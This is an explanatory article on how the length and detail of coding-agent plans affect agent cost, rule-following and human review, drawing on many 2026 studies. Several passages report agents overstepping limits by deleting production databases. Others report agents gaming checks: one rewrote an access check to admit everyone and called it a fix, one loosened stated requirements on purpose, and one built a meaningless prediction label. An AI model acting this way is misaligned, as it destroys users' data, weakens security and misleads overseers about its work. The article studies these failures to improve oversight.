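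Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software platform Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the company PocketOS's production database and its backup during a migration in 2026. A longer description of the migration would have helped only if it had told the agent not to touch the production database and the agent had obeyed. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would have been safer, because that protection doesn't depend on which instructions the agent reads or how it interprets them.

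### What agents choose when the plan is silent

When a plan leaves a choice open, the agent usually makes it in a predictable way. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents to add a feature to a small task-management web app. The study examined six decisions with two acceptable answers each, such as whether to send a task's ID as a number or as text. When there was no relevant code to copy, all four models tested preferred the same answer for each decision.

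Existing code overrode those preferences almost every time. When the rest of the application consistently used the other answer, the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials. Their instructions told them to follow the existing code's conventions, so this result partly measures obedience. The agents' choice also depended on which files used the unusual answer. They adopted it in 96% of trials when it appeared in three files dealing with tasks, but in only 4% when it appeared in three similar files dealing with projects.

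The existing code most similar to the password reset is the sign-in page. If that page shows "no such account" for an unknown address, an agent adding a reset page may well do the same, even though security guides advise against it. Before approving a short plan, a developer could therefore look at the code the agent is most likely to copy and add a line to the plan wherever the new feature should differ.

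One such line is usually enough. In four open-source projects, Zhu and colleagues added a written rule favouring a different choice from the one in the existing code. The agents produced working code that made the new choice in 117 of 120 attempts with the rule, and in none of 120 without it. In the task application, a written rule also worked better than an example. Two agents succeeded in 59 of 60 trials when they read a sentence saying that the new choice took priority, and in 38 of 60 when they saw only a snippet of code demonstrating it.

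Agents' tendency to follow instructions also makes outdated rules dangerous. Abdo and Brom cite a test of 320 runs in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file instead of the current code in 90.1% of choices when no one had added a correction.

Agents are just as predictable in their choice of technology. In one of the experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), models wrote small Python programs and could use any library. Every model chose requests for fetching web pages and Pydantic for checking data, every time. Both are popular and reasonable choices, so a plan needs to mention a library mainly when the company has a reason to avoid the usual one.

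On real projects, agents also seem cautious about adding libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that most of the libraries they added were for testing and development, and that their choices followed the norms of each programming language. So an agent would probably use the booking application's existing email provider without being told, although the study counted code libraries, not outside services.

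None of these choices is much like deciding who can get into an account. A scenario from Qu and colleagues comes closer. A test of an administrator's page fails with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the access check to let everybody through, left a comment saying that authentication "would go here", and reported the change as a fix.

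The request did not include keeping the page protected, because hardly anyone would think to ask for that. Qu and colleagues designed 30 scenarios to tempt agents to bypass a safeguard. Claude Code and Gemini CLI went out of scope in more than a third of runs, Codex in about a quarter, and OpenHands in about 3%. We can infer little about ordinary work from so few scenarios of this kind, but they do show that an agent can give up something important to achieve the one result it was asked for.

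### How a wrong choice affects later work

A bad choice does more harm if the agent builds on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this for mistakes that nobody catches. They used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to create 280 chains, each with 20 requests to change the same software. The agent received each request in a new conversation and started with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

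Ten models completed an average of 95% of requests when taking them one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. Much of that drop is expected, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row only about 36% of the time. The chain figure is higher than 36% because it counts only the final state of the software, so an agent can recover from an earlier mistake.

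Requests that followed an uncaught mistake failed much more often than other requests. Some of them were harder to begin with, so Cuadron and Gupta also gave the same requests to agents starting from the human developers' correct code. Those agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than agents building on the mistake, which is better evidence that mistakes spread. Whether a person or an agent had written the earlier code made little difference, as long as it was correct.

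More detailed plans might not have prevented many of these failures. The requests averaged about 600 words, and three models from different families had checked that each one covered what the hidden tests required. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. A plan for a password reset can't list everything in the booking application that should keep working. Running the application's existing tests after each change covers far more than any list in a plan could.

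When Cuadron and Gupta asked the models to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. But simply telling an agent that its work had failed and giving it one chance to repair it raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise users to try each feature before asking for another that depends on it.

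An unreviewed design choice can also spread unnoticed because the code works and no test fails. Suppose the agent writes the full password reset link to the server's log. A month later, the company asks for sign-in by emailed link. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent will copy the nearest similar code, so the new links will end up in the log too. Trying out the feature won't reveal this. Someone has to read the code or the log, or have covered logging in the plan.

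## What added detail does to the agent's cost and accuracy

Detail reduces wrong guesses, but supporters of short plans think it also burdens the agent. OpenAI's report that leaner system prompts raised scores and cut token use suggests the same. (Tokens here are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that its provider charges for, and have nothing to do with password resets.)

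A detailed document can cost money both when an agent writes it and when an agent works from it, and its contents are useful only if the agent follows them. A study that measures just one of these three factors can make detail look free or wasteful.

### Working from a full specification or a bare one

Smékal (2026) ran the most direct test of implementation cost in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, giving the model Kimi K3 the same five programming tasks with varying amounts of description. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. In one, a data library silently changed the type of some whole numbers when it rearranged a table.

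Each full specification followed GitHub's Spec Kit template and had eight sections. The user story described who needed the change and why. The acceptance scenarios gave concrete cases in the form "given this data, when the user does this, then that happens". The success criteria set out much the same requirements in general terms, for example that no existing behaviour gets worse.

Smékal made nine shorter versions by removing sections. An eleventh version contained only the output of the failing tests, as a developer in a hurry might paste it, and a twelfth gave the agent the finished code change. The agent made 2,700 runs in total, working from each version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

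The table shows how each cut changed the average cost of a run and the number of turns, which are rounds of the agent's loop.

| Removed from the full specification | Change in cost | 90% interval for cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything but the header and user story | +29.7% | +5.1% to +58.7% | +16.4% |
| Everything but the header, requirements and success criteria | +26.4% | −2.8% to +62.6% | +16.0% |
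| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% | −5.3% to +32.3% | +7.0% |
| User story and acceptance scenarios | +10.3% | −8.8% to +34.2% | +7.3% |
| Functional requirements | −2.4% | −11.8% to +5.8% | −0.6% |
| Edge cases | −2.6% | −9.5% to +4.3% | −1.4% |
| Assumptions | −3.1% | −9.9% to +5.1% | −0.4% |
| Key entities | −3.3% | −9.2% to +2.8% | −1.6% |
| Success criteria | −5.4% | −12.7% to +2.4% | −1.6% |

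Cutting the specification to a bare user story raised the cost on all five tasks, by 13% on one and 115% on another. With so few tasks, the average increase is uncertain, and a stricter 95% interval for it just includes zero.

Removing the acceptance scenarios made the agent take between 1.6% and 14.1% more turns, which was the only clear effect of removing any single section. Removing the success criteria made no measurable difference, so the agent seems to have benefited more from concrete cases than from general statements of the same requirement. Chacón Sartori's agents also lost a lot of accuracy without worked examples. The pasted test output, which is concrete but unstructured, was the cheapest of the realistic versions on four of the five tasks at low effort. It was also risky, because with it the agent solved one task only 47% of the time.

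A longer document can save money because it costs little for the model to read. The full specifications were between 563 and 938 tokens long, and the provider charges less for text that the model has recently processed. The model's own output made up 2.7% of all the tokens in the experiment but 51.1% of the cost. A few hundred extra tokens of specification therefore pay for themselves if they save the agent a turn or two. The result may not extend to very long documents, such as Abenhaïm's 55-page one.

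The finished code change was by far the cheapest version to work from, at 5% to 19% of the cost of working from the full specification. A plan with exact edits, which OpenAI briefly required from Codex, comes close to a finished change. But somebody has to work out the edits first, and Smékal's figures don't include that work. They also leave out the cost of writing the specifications, which Smékal drafted with Claude Fable 5 and then edited by hand.

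The specification's level of detail affected cost less at maximum effort than at low effort. The most expensive version of the specification cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort, and 1.61 times as much at maximum. Removing the acceptance scenarios added 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% at maximum. According to Smékal, the agent has to do extra reasoning at low effort to recover whatever the specification leaves out, while at maximum effort it reasons at length regardless. Maximum effort raised the average cost of a run from about 12 cents to 56 cents, far more than any cut to the specification did, so a developer who mainly wants to save money may want to look at the effort setting before rewriting the plan.

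The study is much less informative about accuracy. None of the cuts had a credible effect on how often the agent solved the task, but it solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86.3% of the time, which left almost no room for a better specification to help. The result suggests that a specification of this length doesn't confuse the agent, since the average solve rate probably changed by no more than about 7.5 percentage points in either direction.

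### Paying an agent to write the specification

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) included the cost of writing the added detail. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program, such as the database SQLite, from scratch. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Hidden tests then compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

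Normally one agent explores the program and writes the code in a single session. In SpecFirst, one agent explores the program by trying unusual inputs, triggering errors and combining options. It writes what it learns in a specification with six headings, including output format, error patterns and edge cases. A second agent then starts a new session with this specification and writes the code.

| Model | Cost without a specification | Writing the specification | Writing the code from it | Change in total cost | Tests passed, without and with |
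|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $2.56 | $0.95 | $2.84 | +48% | 33.7%, 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $2.03 | $0.50 | $2.68 | +56% | 27.5%, 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.35 | $0.25 | $0.29 | +51% | 39.1%, 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.54 | $3.16 | $2.69 | +130% | 59.0%, 65.1% |

The specification raised the total cost with every model, and with GPT-5.5, writing the specification cost more than writing the code. It also raised the share of tests passed by 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The gain was largest at high pass rates. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests tripled, from 5.5% to 16.5%.

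These results are compatible with Smékal's. Smékal's agent received its specification at no cost, while in SpecFirst an agent first had to discover the contents, which accounted for most of the extra cost. The cost of writing the code changed much less, falling by 17% with GPT-5.4-mini, as Smékal's results would suggest, and rising by 6% to 32% with the other three models. It rose partly because agents with a specification wrote larger and more complete programs. Accuracy also had far more room to improve in SpecFirst, where even GPT-5.5 failed about 40% of the tests without a specification.

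The extra spending might explain part of the gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues think it doesn't, because the agents without a specification always stopped on their own after using 2% to 18% of their allowed turns. But the researchers didn't test telling a single agent to keep exploring or giving it a second pass at the same total cost, so the question remains open.

In one of their cases, GPT-5.5 worked without a specification on gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. Gomplate has a large library of functions in named groups. GPT-5.5 listed all the groups on its fourth turn but never mentioned six of them again, left them out of the finished program, and failed 126 tests as a result. A saved list would have given it something to check its work against.

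An ordinary project, such as adding password resets, has no finished version for the agent to imitate, so it would probably gain less from the same spending than the projects in ProgramBench did.

Chen and colleagues also examined 50 failed tests by hand. In 40% of them, the specification omitted the tested behaviour, described it wrongly or was too vague about it. In 52%, the specification was correct and complete, but the agent didn't follow it.

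### How much of a document the agent obeys

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured obedience more systematically. Its 358 tasks come from 23 repositories, and each has about eight constraints of the kind developers give. One instruction might tell the agent to change files only in a certain folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that it has finished. Fixed rules and a language model check the code and the record of what the agent did.

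Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding agent Cline did best of the 19 combinations of model and tool. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints, and on 19.0% of tasks it met every item on the checklist. The second measure is very strict, because forgetting a line in the final report counts as much as breaking an interface that other programs depend on. The agent also fails if it violates a minor constraint to meet a more important one, even when the instructions tell it to. Five engineers who checked a sample of the constraints judged about 6% of them impossible to meet or likely to block the task.

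Agents were better at obeying limits on the code than instructions about how to work. Averaged over seven models in two tools, they met about two thirds of the constraints on which files to change and on code style, but half of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. When an instruction required one step before another, they did both in the right order 46.7% of the time. An agent is therefore more likely to follow "store the tokens hashed" than "write the failing test first, then the code, then list every command you ran".

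The constraints didn't make the tasks noticeably harder to complete. Across the same 14 combinations, the share of tasks agents completed rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the researchers added the constraints, with small gains for some combinations and small losses for others. This counts against the idea that detail distracts agents from the main task, although an agent that ignores a constraint wouldn't be distracted by it.

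Some models followed constraints much more often in one tool than in another. GPT-5.4-Mini met 60.1% of individual constraints in the coding agent OpenCode and 32.4% in Cline. A model's score in one tool therefore may not predict how well it will follow a plan in another.

### Requirements the agent decides to read differently

Agents sometimes break requirements they have noticed. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets the requirement, then settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough.

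Their main example is a change to cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The change was to let the library keep the fields that convert correctly when others fail. A method called "refine" then had to repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted.

The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct. But it also tried to keep the original error for any failed field that the new data didn't cover, which nobody had asked for. So it merged all the old data with all the new data, even though this could overwrite a field that was already fine. The agent reinterpreted the requirement to allow the merge, which it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two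 of 69 tests, so the task counted as a failure.

Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The invented examples below apply these types to the 110-word plan for password resets.

| Type of reason | What the plan requires | What the agent might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | A reset ends all the user's sessions | "Sessions" means browser sessions, so the phone app can stay logged in |
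| Narrowed scope | Only the latest link works | Nobody will ask for two links within an hour, so the older one needs no cancelling |
| Lowered standard | Nobody can use the page to find out who has an account | The same message for every address is enough, even if the response time differs |
| Perceived conflict | At most three reset emails an hour | The limit could lock out a customer whose emails go missing, so twenty is safer |

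In each case the developer made the decision and the agent reopened it. A decision-complete plan can't fully prevent this, because the agent adds an assumption that the plan's author never considered. A concrete acceptance case, such as "After a reset, the phone app asks for the new password", is much harder to reinterpret than "all sessions".

To estimate how common this is, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote any code and asked them where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such case in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 105. These figures are rough because they include cases where the agent was still undecided, other AI models did most of the labelling, and nobody checked whether the finished code broke the requirement.

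The agent's results varied with how the researchers asked. It solved 49.6% of the tasks when they told it that the question came from the people maintaining the task description, who wanted to improve it, and afterwards had it recheck each choice. When they asked directly, without that pretext, it solved 43.4%, the same as with no question. Asking it to look for mistakes in its own plan gave 44.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gap between 43.4% and 49.6% is only seven tasks. Still, Wang and Zhang plausibly suggest that an agent doesn't regard a choice it has already accepted as a mistake to report. An agent asked whether it followed the plan may therefore sincerely say yes without mentioning such choices.

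### How many instructions a model can follow at once

A longer plan also contains more instructions for the agent to follow. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a word to avoid. A program checked each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of its essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40, and none with 80. The other four models also dropped to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules. Formatting the rules as a list, a table or ordinary prose made no consistent difference.

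A model can follow most of the rules and still score zero. If failures were independent, Sonnet 5's scores would mean that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% of the time with 40. An essay with 40 rules would then break one or two of them on average, and nobody could predict which.

Older results follow a similar pattern. In a 2025 study that Eliav cites, Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models up to 500 rules. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a threshold and then declined faster. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) used rules for replacing one word with another, and found that GPT-4o mini, an old model by now, could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When the text contained as many words to replace as possible, the model could follow only half as many rules. The figure of 37 or 38 is close to Horthy's limit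 of 40 instructions per prompt, but none of the experiments involved writing software.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) adds that seven models all followed rules less well when the rules came later in the list, and as the models got further into their answers. The experiment again used artificial rules, but it gives another reason to put the decisions that could do the most harm first in a plan.

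Coding agents probably do better than these tests suggest. An essay writer has to satisfy every rule in one piece of text, while an agent implementing a plan usually needs only a few lines of it at a time, and can reread the plan and run tests. But the plan is rarely the agent's only source of rules. Many repositories have an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), these instructions have a median length of 818 words, and about half of the statements in them are rules.

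### Whether standing instructions help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested instruction files with four combinations of coding agent and model. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written an instruction file. The agents worked on each task without a file and with a model-generated one. In the smaller projects, they also worked on each task with the developers' file.

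The generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points in the well-known projects and 2 points in the smaller ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All these differences could easily be due to chance. The generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

Agents generally followed the instruction files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With instruction files, agents also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Many instruction files contain overviews of the repository, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only what the agent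 couldn't learn from the repository, such as an unusual convention. The current version of their evaluation supports only the conclusion that instruction files don't reliably improve success, though some later work cites it as showing that they reduce success.

Results from follow-up studies are more consistent on accuracy than on cost. In Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks with and without context files, and the files made no measurable difference to correctness. The study was small enough to miss a difference of about 10 percentage points. In the near misses, the agents had mostly failed at designing or writing the code, and no fact from the file would have prevented that. Khatri also cites Lulla and colleagues, who found that the files made agents faster and reduced their output. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) lists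 another evaluation in which the files improved success.

One repository in Khatri's study suggests why the results on cost vary. Its file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it, which helped cut the total time by about a quarter. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but such a warning is worth including because the agent would otherwise learn how long the tests take only by running them.

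A standing instruction file differs from a plan and would rarely include a line such as "accounts with single sign-on get no reset link". The studies also measure success by tests, so they can't show whether a file prevented a bad choice that no test covers. They do suggest that a plan shouldn't describe code the agent will read anyway.

### Turning requirements into checks

When a requirement must hold, a developer can enforce it in code as well as write it down. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks that run outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when ContextCov enforced them, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. Abdo and Brom cite a similar contrast from a project that used AI agents to write and review scientific software. Loops whose limits were enforced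 in code stayed within them, but one loop whose limit was only in the prompt reached 67 rounds when it should have stopped at 30.

Some lines in a plan are easy to turn into tests. A test can request four password resets for one account within an hour and check that only three emails go out. It will fail if the agent has decided that a limit of twenty is safer. But the agent may write that test itself, and it may write one that allows twenty. The developer should therefore read the tests for the most important requirements, or write those few by hand.

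## How much of a longer plan reviewers read

If reviewers read a smaller share of a plan as it gets longer, adding detail can reduce the number of decisions they consider, even though it leaves the agent fewer to make after approval.

### Who reads the whole specification

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026 about how they review specs. Eight of them had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. The researchers also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments, and 36,890 spec files from 266 active public repositories.

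Only three of the 13 people who hadn't released a tool read specs in full.

| How they review a spec | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| Read all of it | 3 | 4 |
| Read part of it or skim | 6 | 1 |
| Leave it mainly to other agents | 4 | 1 |
| No clear answer | 0 | 2 |

The people who read everything typically worked in organisations where a team reviews each spec. In one, several people went through the spec in sections, and in another a technical lead had to approve it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore think the workplace may explain the difference between the two groups as much as people's roles do.

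Partial reading is riskiest when approving the spec is the main human check. Ten of the 21 worked this way, letting agents write the code with little supervision after approval and relying on automated tests and reviewing agents. Three of these ten read the spec in full, three read part of it, three left the reading mainly to agents, and one gave no clear answer. Six of the ten may therefore have approved decisions that no human had read before the code was written.

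Many participants described putting more effort into planning to save rework later. One team on Reddit found that spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months, the team couldn't prove that the code had improved. One interviewee complained that 80% of tokens went into making a plan. Another doubted that specs saved any time, because checking the code still took as many hours.

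Several tool users said specs added to their mental load because long documents written by agents are hard to read. Some tool makers said specs reduced mental load because reading a concise spec had replaced reading code. The difference in length could explain much of this disagreement.

Implementation detail accounts for some of that length. It appears in 77.6% of specs and fills at least a section in 58.2%. Users add some of it because the agent couldn't work out internal interfaces and conventions alone. But 75% of the specs with implementation detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. These can change when someone reorganises the code, even if the software behaves as before, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such specs go out of date sooner. They inferred this rather than measuring it, and none of their participants mentioned it.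 It is plausible, though, and a reader who finds outdated function names in a spec would have less reason to trust the rest of it.

Agarwal and colleagues don't think everyone should read everything, because the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria state what the person wants, while much of the rest is there for the agent. Eleven participants based their checking on acceptance criteria or on tests that people had defined, and only two of them called verification hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The sample is small and self-reported, but the results suggest that someone reading only part of a plan should start with the acceptance criteria. That works only if the acceptance criteria include the consequential decisions, and a Codex plan may list some of those under its assumptions instead.

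### What repositories show about review

Public repositories contain few signs that anyone other than the author reads a spec. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has ever changed a spec. Agarwal and colleagues found 1,731 comments on particular lines of specs, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People started only 112 comment threads, in 31 of the 266 repositories.

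None of this shows how much anybody read. A developer can read every line of a spec in an editor, approve it and leave no trace. Teams also discuss specs in meetings and chats, and some projects save specs without opening a pull request, so GitHub has no review to record.

The figure for files with a single author is probably too high as well. The histories leave out edits made before a file moved to a new folder, and OpenSpec, the tool used for 78.4% of the files, moves the spec for each change into an archive when the work is finished. Anyone who edited the spec only before that move isn't counted. The interviews are better evidence about reading, although people who volunteer to talk about specs for an hour probably care about them more than most.

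### When a longer plan gets fewer decisions considered

The password-reset example shows how a more detailed plan can lose its advantage if the developer reads less of it. Suppose a developer reads 90% of the one-page plan, which states five of the twelve decisions, and 35% of the full specification, which states all twelve. These reading rates are invented. Assume also that the decisions are spread evenly through each document and that the developer considers every decision they read. They would then consider 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 decisions in the plan and 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 in the specification.

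The specification states more than twice as many decisions as the plan, but the developer considers slightly fewer. To match the plan, they would have to read 37.5% of the specification (4.5 ÷ 12). If they read 50%, they would consider six decisions, and the specification would be clearly better.

Counting only consequential decisions changes the answer, because the plan states three of them and the specification states ten. If they are evenly spaced, the developer considers 2.7 consequential decisions in the plan and 3.5 in the specification. The developer now has to read only 27% of the specification to consider as many as in the plan.

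The order of decisions also matters if the developer reads from the top and stops partway. The table also includes the earlier 110-word plan, which states the ten consequential decisions and omits the other two.

| Document | Share read | All decisions considered | Consequential, spread evenly | Consequential, most important first | Consequential, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
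| One-page plan | 90% | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Full specification | 35% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 110-word plan | 90% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the specification opens with the token table and the password rules, the developer considers 2.2 consequential decisions, fewer than with the one-page plan. Moving those two lines to the end raises the number to 4.2 with no extra reading. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend that tools show requirements before implementation detail.

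The 110-word plan does best by a wide margin, but someone had to know which ten decisions to include. A team could have the agent write the long version first and then select the lines that need human review. The approver would depend on whoever selected them.

Real readers behave less neatly than the calculation assumes. A developer worried about single sign-on may search for that phrase and ignore everything else. The calculation also treats reading a line as considering it, so it overstates how much of each document reviewers consider.

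GitHub Next puts average silent reading at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 3,000-word plan takes nearly 13 minutes to read, though by GitHub Next's estimate of model speed, an agent could write it in about 40 seconds. The 110-word plan takes about half a minute to read. A developer who reads 35% of the long plan spends less than four and a half minutes on it.

Judging a plan's decisions takes longer than just reading them. Monperrus's limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes implies a pace of about 100 words a minute. At that pace, the 3,000-word plan would take half an hour to review, and a developer who approves four such plans a day would spend two hours on them.

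Most plans aren't that long. The saved plans that Abubakar and colleagues found averaged 876 words, which take less than nine minutes to read at the slower speed. Agarwal and colleagues found a median of 1,286 words for specs written with Spec Kit, which take about 13 minutes. Most developers could find that much time for one important change, but it is harder if every small change comes with a document of the same size, as Böckeler found with Kiro.

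### What people catch when they do read

A reviewer who misses a mistake in a plan may miss it again in the code, because some developers later use the plan to judge the code. Several participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. They took a good-looking plan as a sign of good work and checked the plan instead of the code.

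*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on reviewing plans for everyday tasks rather than coding. GPT-3.5 wrote plans for six tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a television repair, and three of the plans were flawed. The 248 participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. About half of them could edit the plans first.

One task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody split the step. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit to participants, but only 11% and 20% of the two groups that couldn't edit the plan distrusted it.

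Between 3% and 21% of people in those groups distrusted the other two flawed plans. Trusting these plans was not always a mistake, because the agent completed one task in about three quarters of runs and the other in just over 40%. But people also trusted the three correct plans 81% to 97% of the time, so they were approving nearly everything.

Being able to edit the plans didn't make people better at judging them. Of the 121 participants who could change the plans, 104 changed at least one. They improved the currency plan slightly on average but made all three correct plans slightly worse, and they found the work more mentally demanding. A tool that records whether someone edited a plan therefore doesn't measure how well they reviewed it.

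These paid online participants had little at stake and hadn't asked for any of the errands. A developer planning a change to their own software should do better, but two studies of finished work suggest that professional knowledge and a clear list of requirements solve only part of the problem.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so someone had to decide what would count as leaving. Without intervention, the agent made up a label from some of the columns and then used the same columns to predict it, which made the model's high accuracy meaningless. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Participants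 who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch a mistake that nothing points out. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on short tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The participants could reopen the full list of requirements at any time, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 such tasks.

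Participants who missed a mistake were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks. Time was a better guide than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the mistake, but participants who found it also spent a larger share of the task not typing, which is consistent with reading or thinking. If a developer approves a plan after a minute, feeling sure of it is little evidence that the plan is right.

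The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with coding agents made no measurable difference. Seeing a recent failure may also have helped people catch mistakes for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. With so few tasks, this is only a hint, but a developer whose agent has just produced several good plans may also be more likely to miss a mistake in the next one.

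A plan's format may matter as well as its length. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people a web-browsing agent's answers, each with one of three kinds of summary. When an answer was wrong, people recognised the problem 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who missed an error often said that the process looked reasonable.

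Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People also took the longest on wrong answers when they used the list of assumptions, at about nine minutes each. When the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, another small group found errors faster but was no more accurate overall. Those who missed an error were more confident than people using the old interface.

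Even so, the result suggests a risk in plans that consist mainly of steps, as most saved plans do. For example, a plan for a password reset might say "Create a table, add an endpoint, send the email." Those steps are reasonable, but a reader can agree with all of them without asking who should be able to use the reset. Adding "Assumes that customers with single sign-on may set a password" would at least draw the reader's attention to that question.

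Reviewers may catch more problems if they have something specific to look for. In a 1995 experiment on requirements documents, cited by Abdo and Brom, inspectors who followed scenarios aimed at particular kinds of fault found more faults than those who used a general checklist or no method. For the password reset, one reviewer could read the plan as someone who has stolen a copy of the database, and another as an employer whose staff must sign in through the company's own login. Each would have a reason to notice a missing line that a general reader might overlook.

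### What review by another agent finds

Since people read slowly and miss things, a second agent could review the plan. An agent checked Abdo and Brom's 20 documents against a list of defects and, on first review, found blocking defects in 15 of them, including all four specifications and all four task lists.

Across the reviewer's 111 reports, the most common blocking complaints were technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria, and checks that nobody could run as written. Its blocking complaints also included documents making decisions they shouldn't, which it cited six times in specifications and five times in task lists. The reviewer can therefore sometimes point out an unreviewed decision directly.

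The 15 of 20 figure is weaker evidence about software than it looks, because the reports come from four projects that produced books, a research dossier and a research paper. Nobody checked whether the defects were real or how many the reviewing agent missed. The agent reported defects in 106 of 111 reviews, although its instructions said that finding none was normal. Data from three of the projects also cover 30 repeat reviews of documents in which the agent had previously found no blocking defect. Six of those reviews reported one, though the documents had changed in between.

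A reviewing agent's ability to find defects depends on what it has seen. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested this with 47 public design documents. A model planted nine defects in each document, and another session invented a conversation in which a developer and an agent agreed on the design. Anthropic's Opus model then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it. Three models, one of them also an Opus model, judged whether its reports mentioned the planted defects.

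| Planted defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document contradicts what the developer agreed | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document contradicts itself, has a wrong fact or omits a failure case | 88.4% | 87.5% |

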